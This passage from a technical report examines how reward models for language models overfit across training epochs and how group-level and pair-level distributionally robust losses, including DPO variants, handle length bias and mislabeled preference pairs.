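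Ordinary weight decay also pulls a fully fine-tuned model toward zero rather than toward the pretrained model. A penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, which Zhai and colleagues study and FaRM uses, makes more sense for a reward model.

**Low-rank adapters** freeze the pretrained weights and train a small correction to each weight matrix, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The adapters in the DPO experiments were of a typical size and added 0.5% to 1.5% as many parameters as the original model. Adapters this small can still have far more parameters than there are training pairs, since 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 35 million parameters, or 3,500 for each pair in a dataset of 10,000. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trained reward models for two epochs with adapters but only one without them, because training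 all the weights overfits more easily.

Normal amounts of weight decay don't seem to help adapters much. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found no significant change in performance or in memorization, measured by how easily an attacker could tell which examples were in the training data. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that the default of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence, and that a very large decay on the adapter matrix $B$ alone worked best. Since $B$ normally starts at zero, shrinking it moves the model back toward its pretrained state.

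**Margin limits.** A developer can stop margins from growing indefinitely by training the model to give each recorded choice a probability of 95% instead of 100%, which makes the best margin 2.94. This doesn't restore the effect of group weights by itself, because a model that can fit all its data will reach that margin on every pair whatever the weights are. Weights stop mattering under the squared loss for the same reason.

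A limit that varies between pairs may be more useful. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) shows that its robust loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on confident predictions, and that the penalty is larger when the preference is ambiguous. Applied to a reward model, this penalty would discourage large margins on pairs that annotators disagree about and allow large margins on clear pairs. It requires an estimate of each preference's strength, which a single recorded choice does not provide.

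## Whether one pass over the data avoids the problem

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch (one pass over the data). The classifiers whose training losses fell to nearly zero were trained for many epochs, up to 300 on Waterbirds. If a reward model is trained on each preference pair only once, its losses may never become small enough that group weights stop mattering.

### Losses on pairs the model has not seen

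At each step, training first computes the loss on a batch of pairs and then uses it to change the parameters. During the first pass, the parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$ depend only on earlier pairs. If the next pair $z_t$ is an independent draw from group $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t; z_t)\mid\theta_t\big] = L_g^{\text{new}}(\theta_t)$$

On the first pass, the model has not yet trained on the pairs in the current batch, so a group's loss in the batch is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data. On the second pass, the parameters $\theta_t$ already depend on the pair $z_t$, so the pair's loss tends to be lower than a new pair's, and the generalization gap returns.

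Suppose a reward model's loss on new pairs is 0.50 for the length-aligned group and 0.85 for the length-conflicting group. In the first pass, group DRO sets its weights using roughly these numbers. After several passes, the recorded losses might be 0.20 and 0.25, even if the losses on new pairs haven't improved. The conflicting group's weight would then grow only a seventh as fast relative to the other group's.

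*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) analyzes training on fresh examples. It proves that if each step uses one new example from each of $m$ groups, then after $T$ steps the highest group loss on new data exceeds the best possible value by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log m/T}$. Like the other guarantees for group DRO, this one requires convex losses, so it doesn't cover training a whole network.

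Even if the argument is right, it establishes only that the weights respond to real failures, not that extra weight can fix them.

### What happens on the second pass

Verhoeven and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They trained reward models on two datasets, PRISM (about 57,900 pairs) and Community (about 137,000). For each dataset, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 25 different subsets, leaving each user's pairs out of five of them, and used low-rank adapters with 22.5 million parameters. In every run, they first trained the model for one epoch of ordinary language modeling on the preferred responses, then for three epochs as a reward model.

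Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first of the three epochs. Accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. In the PRISM runs, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each epoch. The researchers extended five runs to ten epochs, saw the same pattern continue, and concluded that the model had memorized all its training pairs.

The sharp drops are good evidence for the first part of the argument. A model barely changes between the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, so its performance on new pairs cannot have improved much. At the first boundary, the important difference is that the model has already trained on the pairs that follow, so the size of that drop roughly estimates the generalization gap. A developer could record the drop separately for each group to see which groups the model memorizes most, without setting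 aside any data.

The published loss curves combine all the pairs, but other results from the same study suggest that the gap differs between groups. The models handled new pairs well when people preferred a response that complied, but often had to memorize the choice when people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, they also memorized cases where people preferred the response of a usually unpopular language model. By the third epoch, a group of preferred refusals could have a low training loss even though the reward model still misjudged new refusals.

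A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorization. All these comparisons between trained and held-out pairs used models trained for three epochs, so they don't show how much a reward model memorizes in one epoch.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes a more severe failure. Cohere found that its reward models memorized heavily and suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when trained for a second epoch. The report gives no figures for the collapse. The reward model's training targets were probabilities, set to 0.999 for the most trusted pairs, so the best margin for those pairs was 6.9 instead of infinite. If the collapse happened with these targets, limiting the margins wasn't enough to prevent it.

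Both studies found that a second pass over the data did harm. Neither tested whether the model memorized examples during the first pass. A model that collapses after seeing its data twice is probably also sensitive to pairs repeated within one epoch.

### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

An early source for the one-epoch rule is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model trained for one epoch. With several epochs, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly worsened, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

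Some later papers repeat this advice without testing it again. *RLBFF* (2025), from NVIDIA, limits Bradley–Terry reward models to one epoch because they are known to overfit. It cites several papers for this, including *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), which in turn cites the InstructGPT paper. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) separately tested longer training for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got the best results from a single epoch.

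Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on rarely compared responses. Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, training can keep lowering the loss by raising the third response's score without limit, and the reward model ends up ranking a bad response highest.

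One pass makes a single update on the misleading comparison, which limits how far the score can move. Each further pass moves the score further in the same direction. Small groups probably contain more of these rarely compared responses, in which case repetition would hurt those groups most.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded choices with the model's own predicted probabilities. The model then learns from frequent comparisons but learns little from rare ones. The method could work against worst-group training, because the rare comparisons may be the only evidence of what a small group prefers.

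### Reward models that tolerated more epochs

Singhal and colleagues usually stopped training after one or two epochs, when held-out accuracy leveled off. They also trained some reward models for five epochs to study the training process, and accuracy did not fall significantly in that time. The margins on most training pairs, averaged over the later epochs, were still close to zero, so these models were far from fitting all their data.

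In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reward models with 44 million parameters trained for five epochs and ended with similar validation losses. The remaining differences in loss did not predict which models would remain reliable when used for optimization. The model with the highest loss did, unlike some with lower losses.

The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a reward model benchmark. *RewardBench 2* trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, with several learning rates, base models and datasets. In eight of the 18 combinations of base model and data, the highest-scoring model had trained for two epochs. Some of these models may have won by luck, since each was selected from several runs by its score on the benchmark itself. Still, eight of 18 is far too many if a second epoch always does harm. Training for more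 than one epoch did not necessarily hurt the language models that later learned from the scores, either. Some reward models trained with pair-level robust losses have also used two epochs.

The results may disagree partly because the InstructGPT result concerns loss, while *RewardBench 2* measures accuracy. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged but raises the loss on a pair with a margin of −1 from 1.31 to 2.13. Because group DRO sets group weights from losses, an extra epoch that doesn't reduce accuracy could still distort those weights.

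None of these studies reports how the number of epochs affected the worst group.

### How repetition returns in a single epoch

An epoch normally means that training draws as many pairs as the dataset contains, but with group weights the model may not see each pair exactly once.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs belong to a small group, and group DRO gives that group a weight of one third. If the developer applies the weight by sampling, 33,333 of the 100,000 draws come from the small group, and the model trains on each of that group's pairs about 33 times. There are no new pairs left in the group after 3,000 draws, or 3% of the epoch. For the other 97%, the group's recorded loss comes from pairs the model has already trained on. About a third of the larger group's pairs are never drawn.

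The developer could instead use every pair once and give the small group's losses more weight. But then a few heavily weighted pairs have a large influence on each gradient. If the pairs in a batch have weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and their gradients are equally variable, the gradient noise is the same as in an unweighted batch of $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ pairs. The table shows the options for 1,000 batches of 100 pairs, with the small group's total weight fixed at one third.

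| Small-group pairs in each batch | Times the model sees each one | Weight of each, relative to a large-group pair | Equivalent unweighted batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 9 pairs |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 37 pairs |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 62 pairs |
| 33 | 33 | 1.0 | 100 pairs |

Using every pair once makes a batch of 100 as noisy as a batch of nine, which matters in practice. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) finds that resampling works better than reweighting because of how stochastic gradient training behaves, even though the two minimize equivalent losses. Resampling is less noisy but repeats pairs, so a developer has to choose between reducing noise and using each pair only once.

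A compromise such as five repeats may be reasonable. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) treats the makeup of the batch and the weights in the loss as separate choices. Its algorithm chooses how many examples to take from each domain to minimize gradient noise, and domains whose examples are similar to one another tend to need fewer. A developer using this in a single-pass run would also have to limit how often each pair can appear.

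Theoretical results are more favorable to using each pair once. Zhang and colleagues consider groups with different numbers of examples. One of their methods spreads the smallest group evenly over the run, which here could mean one small-group pair and 99 others in each of 1,000 batches. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their error bound for each group shrinks about as fast as if the model had trained on that group alone. When they instead sample groups in proportion to size, the bound for the small group is about ten times worse. Both methods multiply each group's loss by a fixed factor, so neither minimizes the highest unweighted group loss.

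### Repetition that the epoch count hides

Pairs can also share text. In the InstructGPT data, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Lambert explains that shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so the developers put all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. This batching also helps group DRO, because training records the losses on all the related pairs before it updates the model on any of them.

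Other datasets have similar overlaps. Community has about three pairs for each turn of a conversation, all with the same preferred response. If a developer shuffles the pairs, one epoch trains the model on that response as the winner about three times. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses PersonalLLM, which has about 25 pairs per prompt, and MultiPref, which has an average of four annotations per pair. Treating each MultiPref annotation as a separate training example would show the model the same two responses an average of four times per epoch.

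Pairs that share only a prompt may be less of a problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied reward models retrained over several rounds and found only modest differences between data with repeated prompts and data in which each prompt appeared once. The experiment measured the resulting language models' performance, not how much the reward models memorized. In iterated training, a repeated prompt usually comes with new responses, which gives the reward model less to memorize than the overlapping pairs in InstructGPT.

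Near-duplicates can have the same effect as exact copies. If 30% of a group's pairs closely resemble earlier ones and have a loss of 0.30, while the rest have a loss of 0.90, the group's recorded average loss is 0.72, so the group looks easier than it would on unfamiliar data.

Training in stages can also repeat data. Cohere trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 better ones. Using different data in each stage avoids a second pass, but any pair or response that appears in both stages is no longer new in the second. The overlap is less obvious in the runs by Verhoeven and colleagues, whose first stage trained the language model on the preferred responses but not the rejected ones. The reward model might then score preferred responses higher partly because it had already been trained on them, which would make even the first-pass losses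 too low. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test for this.

### Whether the weights have time to settle

With large batches, a single pass can include too few updates for the group weights to change much. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trained its reward models for one epoch with batches of up to 512 pairs. With batches of 512, one pass over MultiPref's 9,413 pairs takes fewer than 20 updates. If the weight step size is 0.01 and two groups' losses differ by 0.5, one group's weight would end only 9% larger than the other's. PersonalLLM has 263,256 pairs, enough for roughly 500 updates, after which one weight would be about 12 times the other.

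A larger step size would amplify the noise as much as the real difference. Suppose a group's loss is higher than the others' by $\Delta$, single-pair losses have a standard deviation of $s$, and the pass contains $N_g$ pairs from the group. Ignoring noise in the other groups, the ratio of signal to noise in the logarithm of the group's weight is

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N_g}}{s}$$

The step size and batch size both cancel. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.8$, the ratio is 4.0 for a group of 1,000 pairs and 1.25 for a group of 100. In the smaller group, chance affects the final weight almost as much as the real difference does. Drawing the same 100 pairs again adds no independent evidence about the group's loss.

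Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve during the run, so weights that reach good values only near the end have little effect on the model. If the rate falls to zero, the second half of the pass contributes only 18% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last quarter contributes 2.5%.

Smaller batches allow more updates in one pass. Cohere used batches of 16 in its second stage, and at that size one pass over 350,000 pairs would take almost 22,000 updates. A developer could also estimate the weights in a short pilot run and start the main run from those values instead of equal weights.

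### An experiment to decide the question

The missing experiment with group DRO on length groups could also compare one epoch with several. It could work as follows:

1. Take 90,000 preference pairs grouped by length, remove near-duplicates, and hold out all the pairs from some annotators for testing. Keep pairs with the same prompt in the same batch, and start from a language model that has not trained on the preferred responses.
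2. Train reward models with average loss, with group DRO applied by sampling, and with group DRO applied by weighting the loss.
3. Use three schedules for each method: one epoch over all 90,000 pairs, three epochs over a random 30,000, and three epochs over all 90,000. The first two have the same number of updates, so a difference between them cannot come from longer training.
4. Let the learning rate complete its full decline in every run, tune the methods equally, and repeat each combination with five random seeds.
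5. Record each group's loss before every update, and regularly measure its loss on held-out pairs.

This comes to 45 runs, slightly fewer than the 50 that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on subsets of PRISM and Community.

Comparing the recorded losses with the held-out losses would test the first part of the argument. The two should match during the first pass, and the recorded losses should fall below the held-out losses when pairs start to repeat. In the sampling runs, this would happen much earlier for a small group. If the recorded losses fall below the held-out losses during the first pass even when every pair appears once, the data probably contain hidden repetition.

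If group DRO gives higher worst-group accuracy than average-loss training after one epoch over 90,000 pairs, but has little or no advantage after three epochs over 30,000, repetition is a likely cause. Running one epoch over the same 30,000 pairs would check whether the smaller dataset is the cause instead. If the advantage is similar under every schedule, developers can train reward models for a few epochs without losing it, and can choose the number of epochs for other reasons.

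Group DRO might also show no advantage after one epoch, even though its recorded losses are accurate. The researcher could then repeat the run using the final group weights from the start. If worst-group accuracy improves, the weights had settled too late. If it doesn't, the delay was probably not the main problem, and the researcher could next check the labels in the worst group.

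## Robust losses over individual preference pairs

A pair-level robust loss weights each preference pair individually, with the most weight on the pairs with the highest losses, so it doesn't need the group label that group DRO requires for every pair. If a reward model misjudges a kind of pair that nobody has thought to define as a group, those pairs should have high losses and therefore gain weight.

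The objective is ordinary DRO with a broad uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. This distance is the radius, and a larger radius covers larger changes in the data. Average-loss training gives each of the $n$ pairs in a batch a weight of $1/n$. Robust training instead finds the weights $q_i$ that make the weighted loss as high as possible,

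$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i q_i=1,\;\; D(q,\,1/n)\le\rho$$

and then takes a gradient step on the loss with those weights. Different measures of distance $D$ lead to very different weights.

### Worst-case weights in a batch

Total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_i |q_i-1/n|$, is the amount of weight that moves from some pairs to others. The worst-case weighting takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of ten pairs, each starts with a weight of 0.1. With a radius of 0.2, the two lowest-loss pairs drop to 0, the highest-loss pair rises to 0.3, and the other seven stay at 0.1.

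Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs, which is equivalent to capping every weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the two lowest-loss pairs again get no weight, but the other eight get 0.125 each. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the five highest-loss pairs get 0.2 each.

The chi-squared distance, $\tfrac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i-1)^2$, squares the changes, so one large change uses up more of the radius than several small ones. As long as no weight reaches zero, the solution is

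$$q_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in the batch. The weighted loss is then $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$, so training lowers the spread of the losses as well as their mean. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, define this distance without the factor of one half, so the same radius can mean different things in different papers.

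With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$, the weights are exponential, $q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. A larger radius means a lower temperature $\tau$ and more uneven weights. At $\tau=1$, a pair's weight under the Bradley–Terry loss is proportional to $1/\sigma(m)$.

The table applies all four to the same ten pairs.

| Margin | Loss | Total variation, radius 0.2 | CVaR, worst 80% | Chi-squared, radius 0.2 | KL, temperature 1 |
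|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.083 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.168 | 0.154 |
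| −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 0.346 |

The Bradley–Terry loss already emphasizes hard pairs, because a pair's influence on the parameters is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Even with equal weights, the pair with a margin of −2 supplies 23% of the total influence, and the two easiest pairs together supply 3%. Ignoring easy pairs therefore changes little, and CVaR over the worst 80% raises the hardest pair's share only to 24%. The other three sets raise it to 40% (chi-squared), 49% (total variation) and 52% (KL).

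Total variation also upweights the hardest pair more as batches grow. That pair always gets a weight of $\rho+1/n$, which is about 27 times its ordinary weight with a radius of 0.2 and a batch of 128. CVaR over the worst 80% never gives a pair more than 1.25 times its ordinary weight. Over a whole dataset of 400,000 pairs, the exact total variation solution would put a fifth of the weight on a single pair. Computing the weights batch by batch avoids this, but the hardest pair in an easy batch then gets a large weight even if it isn't very hard.

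### Moving pairs with a Wasserstein set

Unlike these four sets, a Wasserstein set can include pairs that are missing from the data. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wasserstein distance to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The set contains every distribution that the training data can be turned into with a limited amount of this work. The developer chooses how to measure how far the data moves, for example by the distance between embeddings.

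For a reward model that trains only its last layer, this has a simple effect. The margin is $v\cdot d$, where $v$ is the weight vector and $d$ is the difference between the internal states for the two responses. If the difference vectors can move by an average distance of at most $\rho$, the highest possible expected loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i+\rho\,\lVert v\rVert$$

This Wasserstein robust loss is the average loss plus a penalty on the length of the weight vector. It gives no extra weight to hard pairs, so in this case Wasserstein robustness is a kind of regularization. There is no such formula for a whole network, and the methods for language models use approximations.

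*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimization models, warns that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar. Adding "not" to a prompt might barely move its embedding but reverse which response is better. Training the reward model to be robust to small movements would then teach it to ignore that word.

### Results on reward models

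In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović tested pair-level weights on explicit reward models. They trained Gemma-2B for two epochs on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, and used total variation to set the weights. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response.

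| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average loss) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At a radius of 0.2, the average rose by 0.6 points. The two averages have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the gain could easily be chance, and 0.2 was also the best of six radii on the same benchmark. The 4.6-point gain on reasoning is about twice its standard error. The best-supported result is the 2.5-point loss on Chat-Hard, about 3.5 times its standard error.

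Chat-Hard was already the weakest category, with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. If the four categories count as groups, the robust loss lowered worst-group accuracy. This is disappointing because extra weight on hard examples might be expected to help with adversarial pairs, in which the worse response is meant to look appealing. Four of the six Chat-Hard subsets contain such pairs.

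The collapse at larger radii is easier to explain. Each processor handled 16 pairs at a time. If it also computed the weights over only those 16, a radius of 0.4 would give the six easiest pairs no weight and the hardest pair 46%. A radius of 1 would make the model learn from only one of the 16.

Mandal and colleagues report their largest gains on subsets of the reasoning category, and these gains come from single runs. Accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 47.7% to 71.1% at a radius of 0.4. The benchmark average in that run was 74.6, but the average over five runs at the same radius was 61.0. The paper also highlights gains of 2.4 to 5.5 points on three sets of coding problems, but these are at a radius of 0.6 or 0.8, whichever did best on each set, so no single model had all these gains.

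Other runs suggest that the improvement in the average depends on the data and the model:

- Without one of the source datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average was 73.6 with average-loss training and 73.7 at a radius of 0.2. A second average-loss run on the same data scored 73.0, so two ordinary runs differed by as much as the headline gain.
- Without a different source, conversations from Chatbot Arena, the averages were 72.5 and 72.4.
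- With the larger Mistral-7B, every radius lowered the average. At 0.2 it fell from 79.3 to 78.8, and Chat-Hard fell from 61.4 to 56.1.

The chi-squared set looks slightly more promising. In single runs without the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average rose from 73.0 to 74.5 at a radius of 0.2. The Chat-Hard score, with its subsets weighted by size, rose from about 45.4 to 47.6, a difference of ten pairs. The average fell to 67.5 at a radius of 0.3, so the useful range of radii seems narrow.

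DPO tolerated much larger radii than the reward models did. When Mandal's team trained Gemma-2B by DPO with total variation weights at a radius of 0.8, its accuracy on Unified-Feedback test pairs was 64.4%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary DPO. At the same radius, the reward models averaged only 54.1 on RewardBench. A loss that works for a DPO policy may therefore fail for a reward model. This matters because the evidence for the best-known alternatives, Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO, WDPO, KLDPO and TPO, comes from language models trained directly on preferences, not from explicit reward models.

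### Mislabeled pairs

Many of the hardest pairs have the wrong label. This is the main objection to pair-level robust losses, and it also applies to error sets. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the reward model is good enough that the mislabeled pairs always have the highest losses. A batch of 16 pairs then has a 56% chance of containing at least one mislabeled pair. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the robust loss raises the mislabeled pairs' average share of the weight from 5% to about 16%. As the reward model improves, the pairs that still have high losses are more likely to be annotators' mistakes, so the robust loss does more harm.

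KL weights are even more sensitive to mislabeled pairs. At a temperature of 1, the influence of a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $e^{-m}$, which has no upper limit. A mislabeled pair with a margin of −5 has 148 times the influence of a pair with a margin of 0, whereas in average-loss training it has only twice the influence. Group DRO is less vulnerable because it gives every pair in a group the same weight, so label noise distorts the weights mainly when the noise differs between groups.

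Outlier-robust DRO discards the pairs with the highest losses and then computes worst-case weights for the rest. In the batch of ten, it might drop the pair with a margin of −2. Total variation with a radius of 0.2 would then give a weight of 0.31 to the pair with a margin of −1. This works if the discarded pairs are mostly mislabeled. But a length-biased model may have its highest losses on correctly labeled pairs, and discarding those would remove the evidence that could correct the bias. The developer also has to guess what fraction to discard.

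A gentler approach is to limit how much influence any pair can have. Sahu and Wells describe R3M, a method for training reward models that treats wrong labels as sparse outliers. It adds a correction $\delta_i$ to each pair's margin and penalizes the size of the correction:

$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

Most corrections stay at zero, but for a badly misordered pair, a large correction reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds. With the best value of $\delta_i$, the pair's influence on the reward model cannot exceed $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.3$, a pair with a margin of −5 has the same influence as one with a margin of 0, so the model still learns from hard pairs but no longer concentrates on the hardest. A worst-case loss does the opposite by giving the hardest pairs the most weight, and R3M is not a DRO method.

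### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO ("Distributionally Robustifying DPO"), a version of DPO for data with pairwise noise, meaning pairs whose recorded preference is wrong. A worst-case loss with exponential weights would amplify this noise, although the method's name and its use of the KL divergence suggest a loss of that kind.

Exponential weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ favor the pairs with the highest losses, while weights proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$ favor those with the lowest. Only the second kind reduces the influence of mislabeled pairs, and Dr. DPO appears to use it. At a temperature of 1, such weights would give the easiest pair in the batch of ten a weight of 0.154 and the hardest 0.019. A pair's influence would be proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of 0 and the same at 2 as at −2.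 The model would then learn mostly from pairs with margins near 0 and very little from pairs it misorders by a wide margin.

That is sensible when confident errors are mostly bad labels. It is wrong for a reward model with a length bias, because the pairs it confidently misorders are the length-conflicting ones. A developer who wants better worst-group accuracy should therefore check the sign of the exponent before using a loss described as distributionally robust.

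### DPO-PRO

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that most robust versions of DPO protect against too much. If the uncertainty set covers prompts, responses and labels together, the worst case can put weight on prompts that users will almost never write. The paper also argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about preferences, because people are inconsistent and disagree. Its method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and allows only the labels to change. The researchers had used it earlier in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*.

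For each pair, DPO-PRO starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response. It then allows this probability to move as far as a chi-squared limit permits, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\hat p = q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

with $\hat p$ kept between 0 and 1. The sign is positive if the model currently favors the second response and negative if it favors the first. Suppose $q = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.1$. While the model favors the first response, it trains as if the probability were 0.67, so its best margin is 0.72 instead of 1.39. If $q$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero. Because each pair has its own formula, the method adds almost no computation.

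If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. This happens for every pair with a single human label, the most common kind of preference data. Kim's team suggests setting $q$ by averaging several annotations, using an estimate from a language model or reward model, or replacing a label of 1 with a slightly smaller number. The last option treats all pairs as equally uncertain.

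The researchers tested DPO-PRO by training the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They treated a reward model's preferences as the truth and mixed them with their opposites, which has the same effect on average as flipping a share of the labels. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

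| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Dr. DPO did best on this measure with 30% of the labels flipped, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level. Dr. DPO also did best at that noise level when GPT-4o mini was the judge, with a win rate of 38.8%, compared with 36.2% for DPO and at most 35.2% for DPO-PRO.

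With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO leads when the reward model is the judge but not when GPT-4o mini is. It leads with both judges only when 60% of the labels are flipped. That test is strange because a response that people prefer 90% of the time then has only a 42% chance of being labeled the better one in training, so the data favor the worse response. The method that learns least from such data will do best. With a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO probably learns little. Even with 30% of the labels flipped, its best margin is zero unless the true preference is stronger than about 88 to 12. Learning little would also explain why its results changed so little between no flipped labels and 30%.

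A second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write reward functions for a simulated maternal health program that must decide whom to phone. Without added noise, the win rates were 55.0% for DPO, 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% of the labels flipped, they were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. Oddly, Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO did much better with worse data, which suggests that the measurements are too noisy to rank the methods.

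DPO-PRO is useful when labels are unreliable, but it doesn't replace worst-group training, because it gives a rare kind of pair no more weight than it had before. If one group makes up 90% of the population that provides the labels, the estimate $q$ will mostly reflect that group's preferences.

### WDPO and KLDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the broad kind of uncertainty set that Kim's team criticizes. It models each data point as a prompt, two responses from the original language model and a label from a Bradley–Terry model, and allows the joint distribution of all four to change. Its WDPO method limits this change by Wasserstein distance, and its KLDPO method limits it by KL divergence. The worst-case distribution under a KL limit weights pairs exponentially by their loss, so KLDPO should be sensitive to mislabeled pairs.

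The theory for both methods assumes log-linear models. The original analysis showed that the squared error in the parameters shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. Sahu and Wells improved this to $d/n$, so a hundred times as much data now reduces the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Non-robust methods have the same rate, so in theory robustness doesn't have to slow learning.

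Sahu and Wells also propose DRO-REBEL, a family of robust methods. These methods train the language model so that its change in preference between two responses matches the difference in their reward scores, instead of using the DPO loss. With a Wasserstein set, the method adds a gradient penalty, and with a KL set, it reweights the examples. The scores come from an existing reward model, so if that model favors longer responses, the language model learns the same bias, and DRO-REBEL's robustness to new prompts doesn't prevent this.

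### TPO

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang combine three kinds of robustness in one DPO objective, each with its own radius:

- The group weights can move away from the training proportions by a limited total variation distance. Standard group DRO allows any mixture.
- The embedding of each prompt can move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The two responses stay the same.
- Up to a share $\rho^S$ of the labels can flip.

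The label part has a simple form. Flipping the label of a pair with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, so the worst case for a correctly ordered pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho^S m$$

Flipping a misordered pair's label would lower the loss, so the worst case leaves that label unchanged. The margin that minimizes the loss is $\log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$, or 2.94 if 5% of labels can flip. Unlike DPO-PRO, this method works with a single label for each pair, but it sets the same target margin for clear and disputed preferences within a group.

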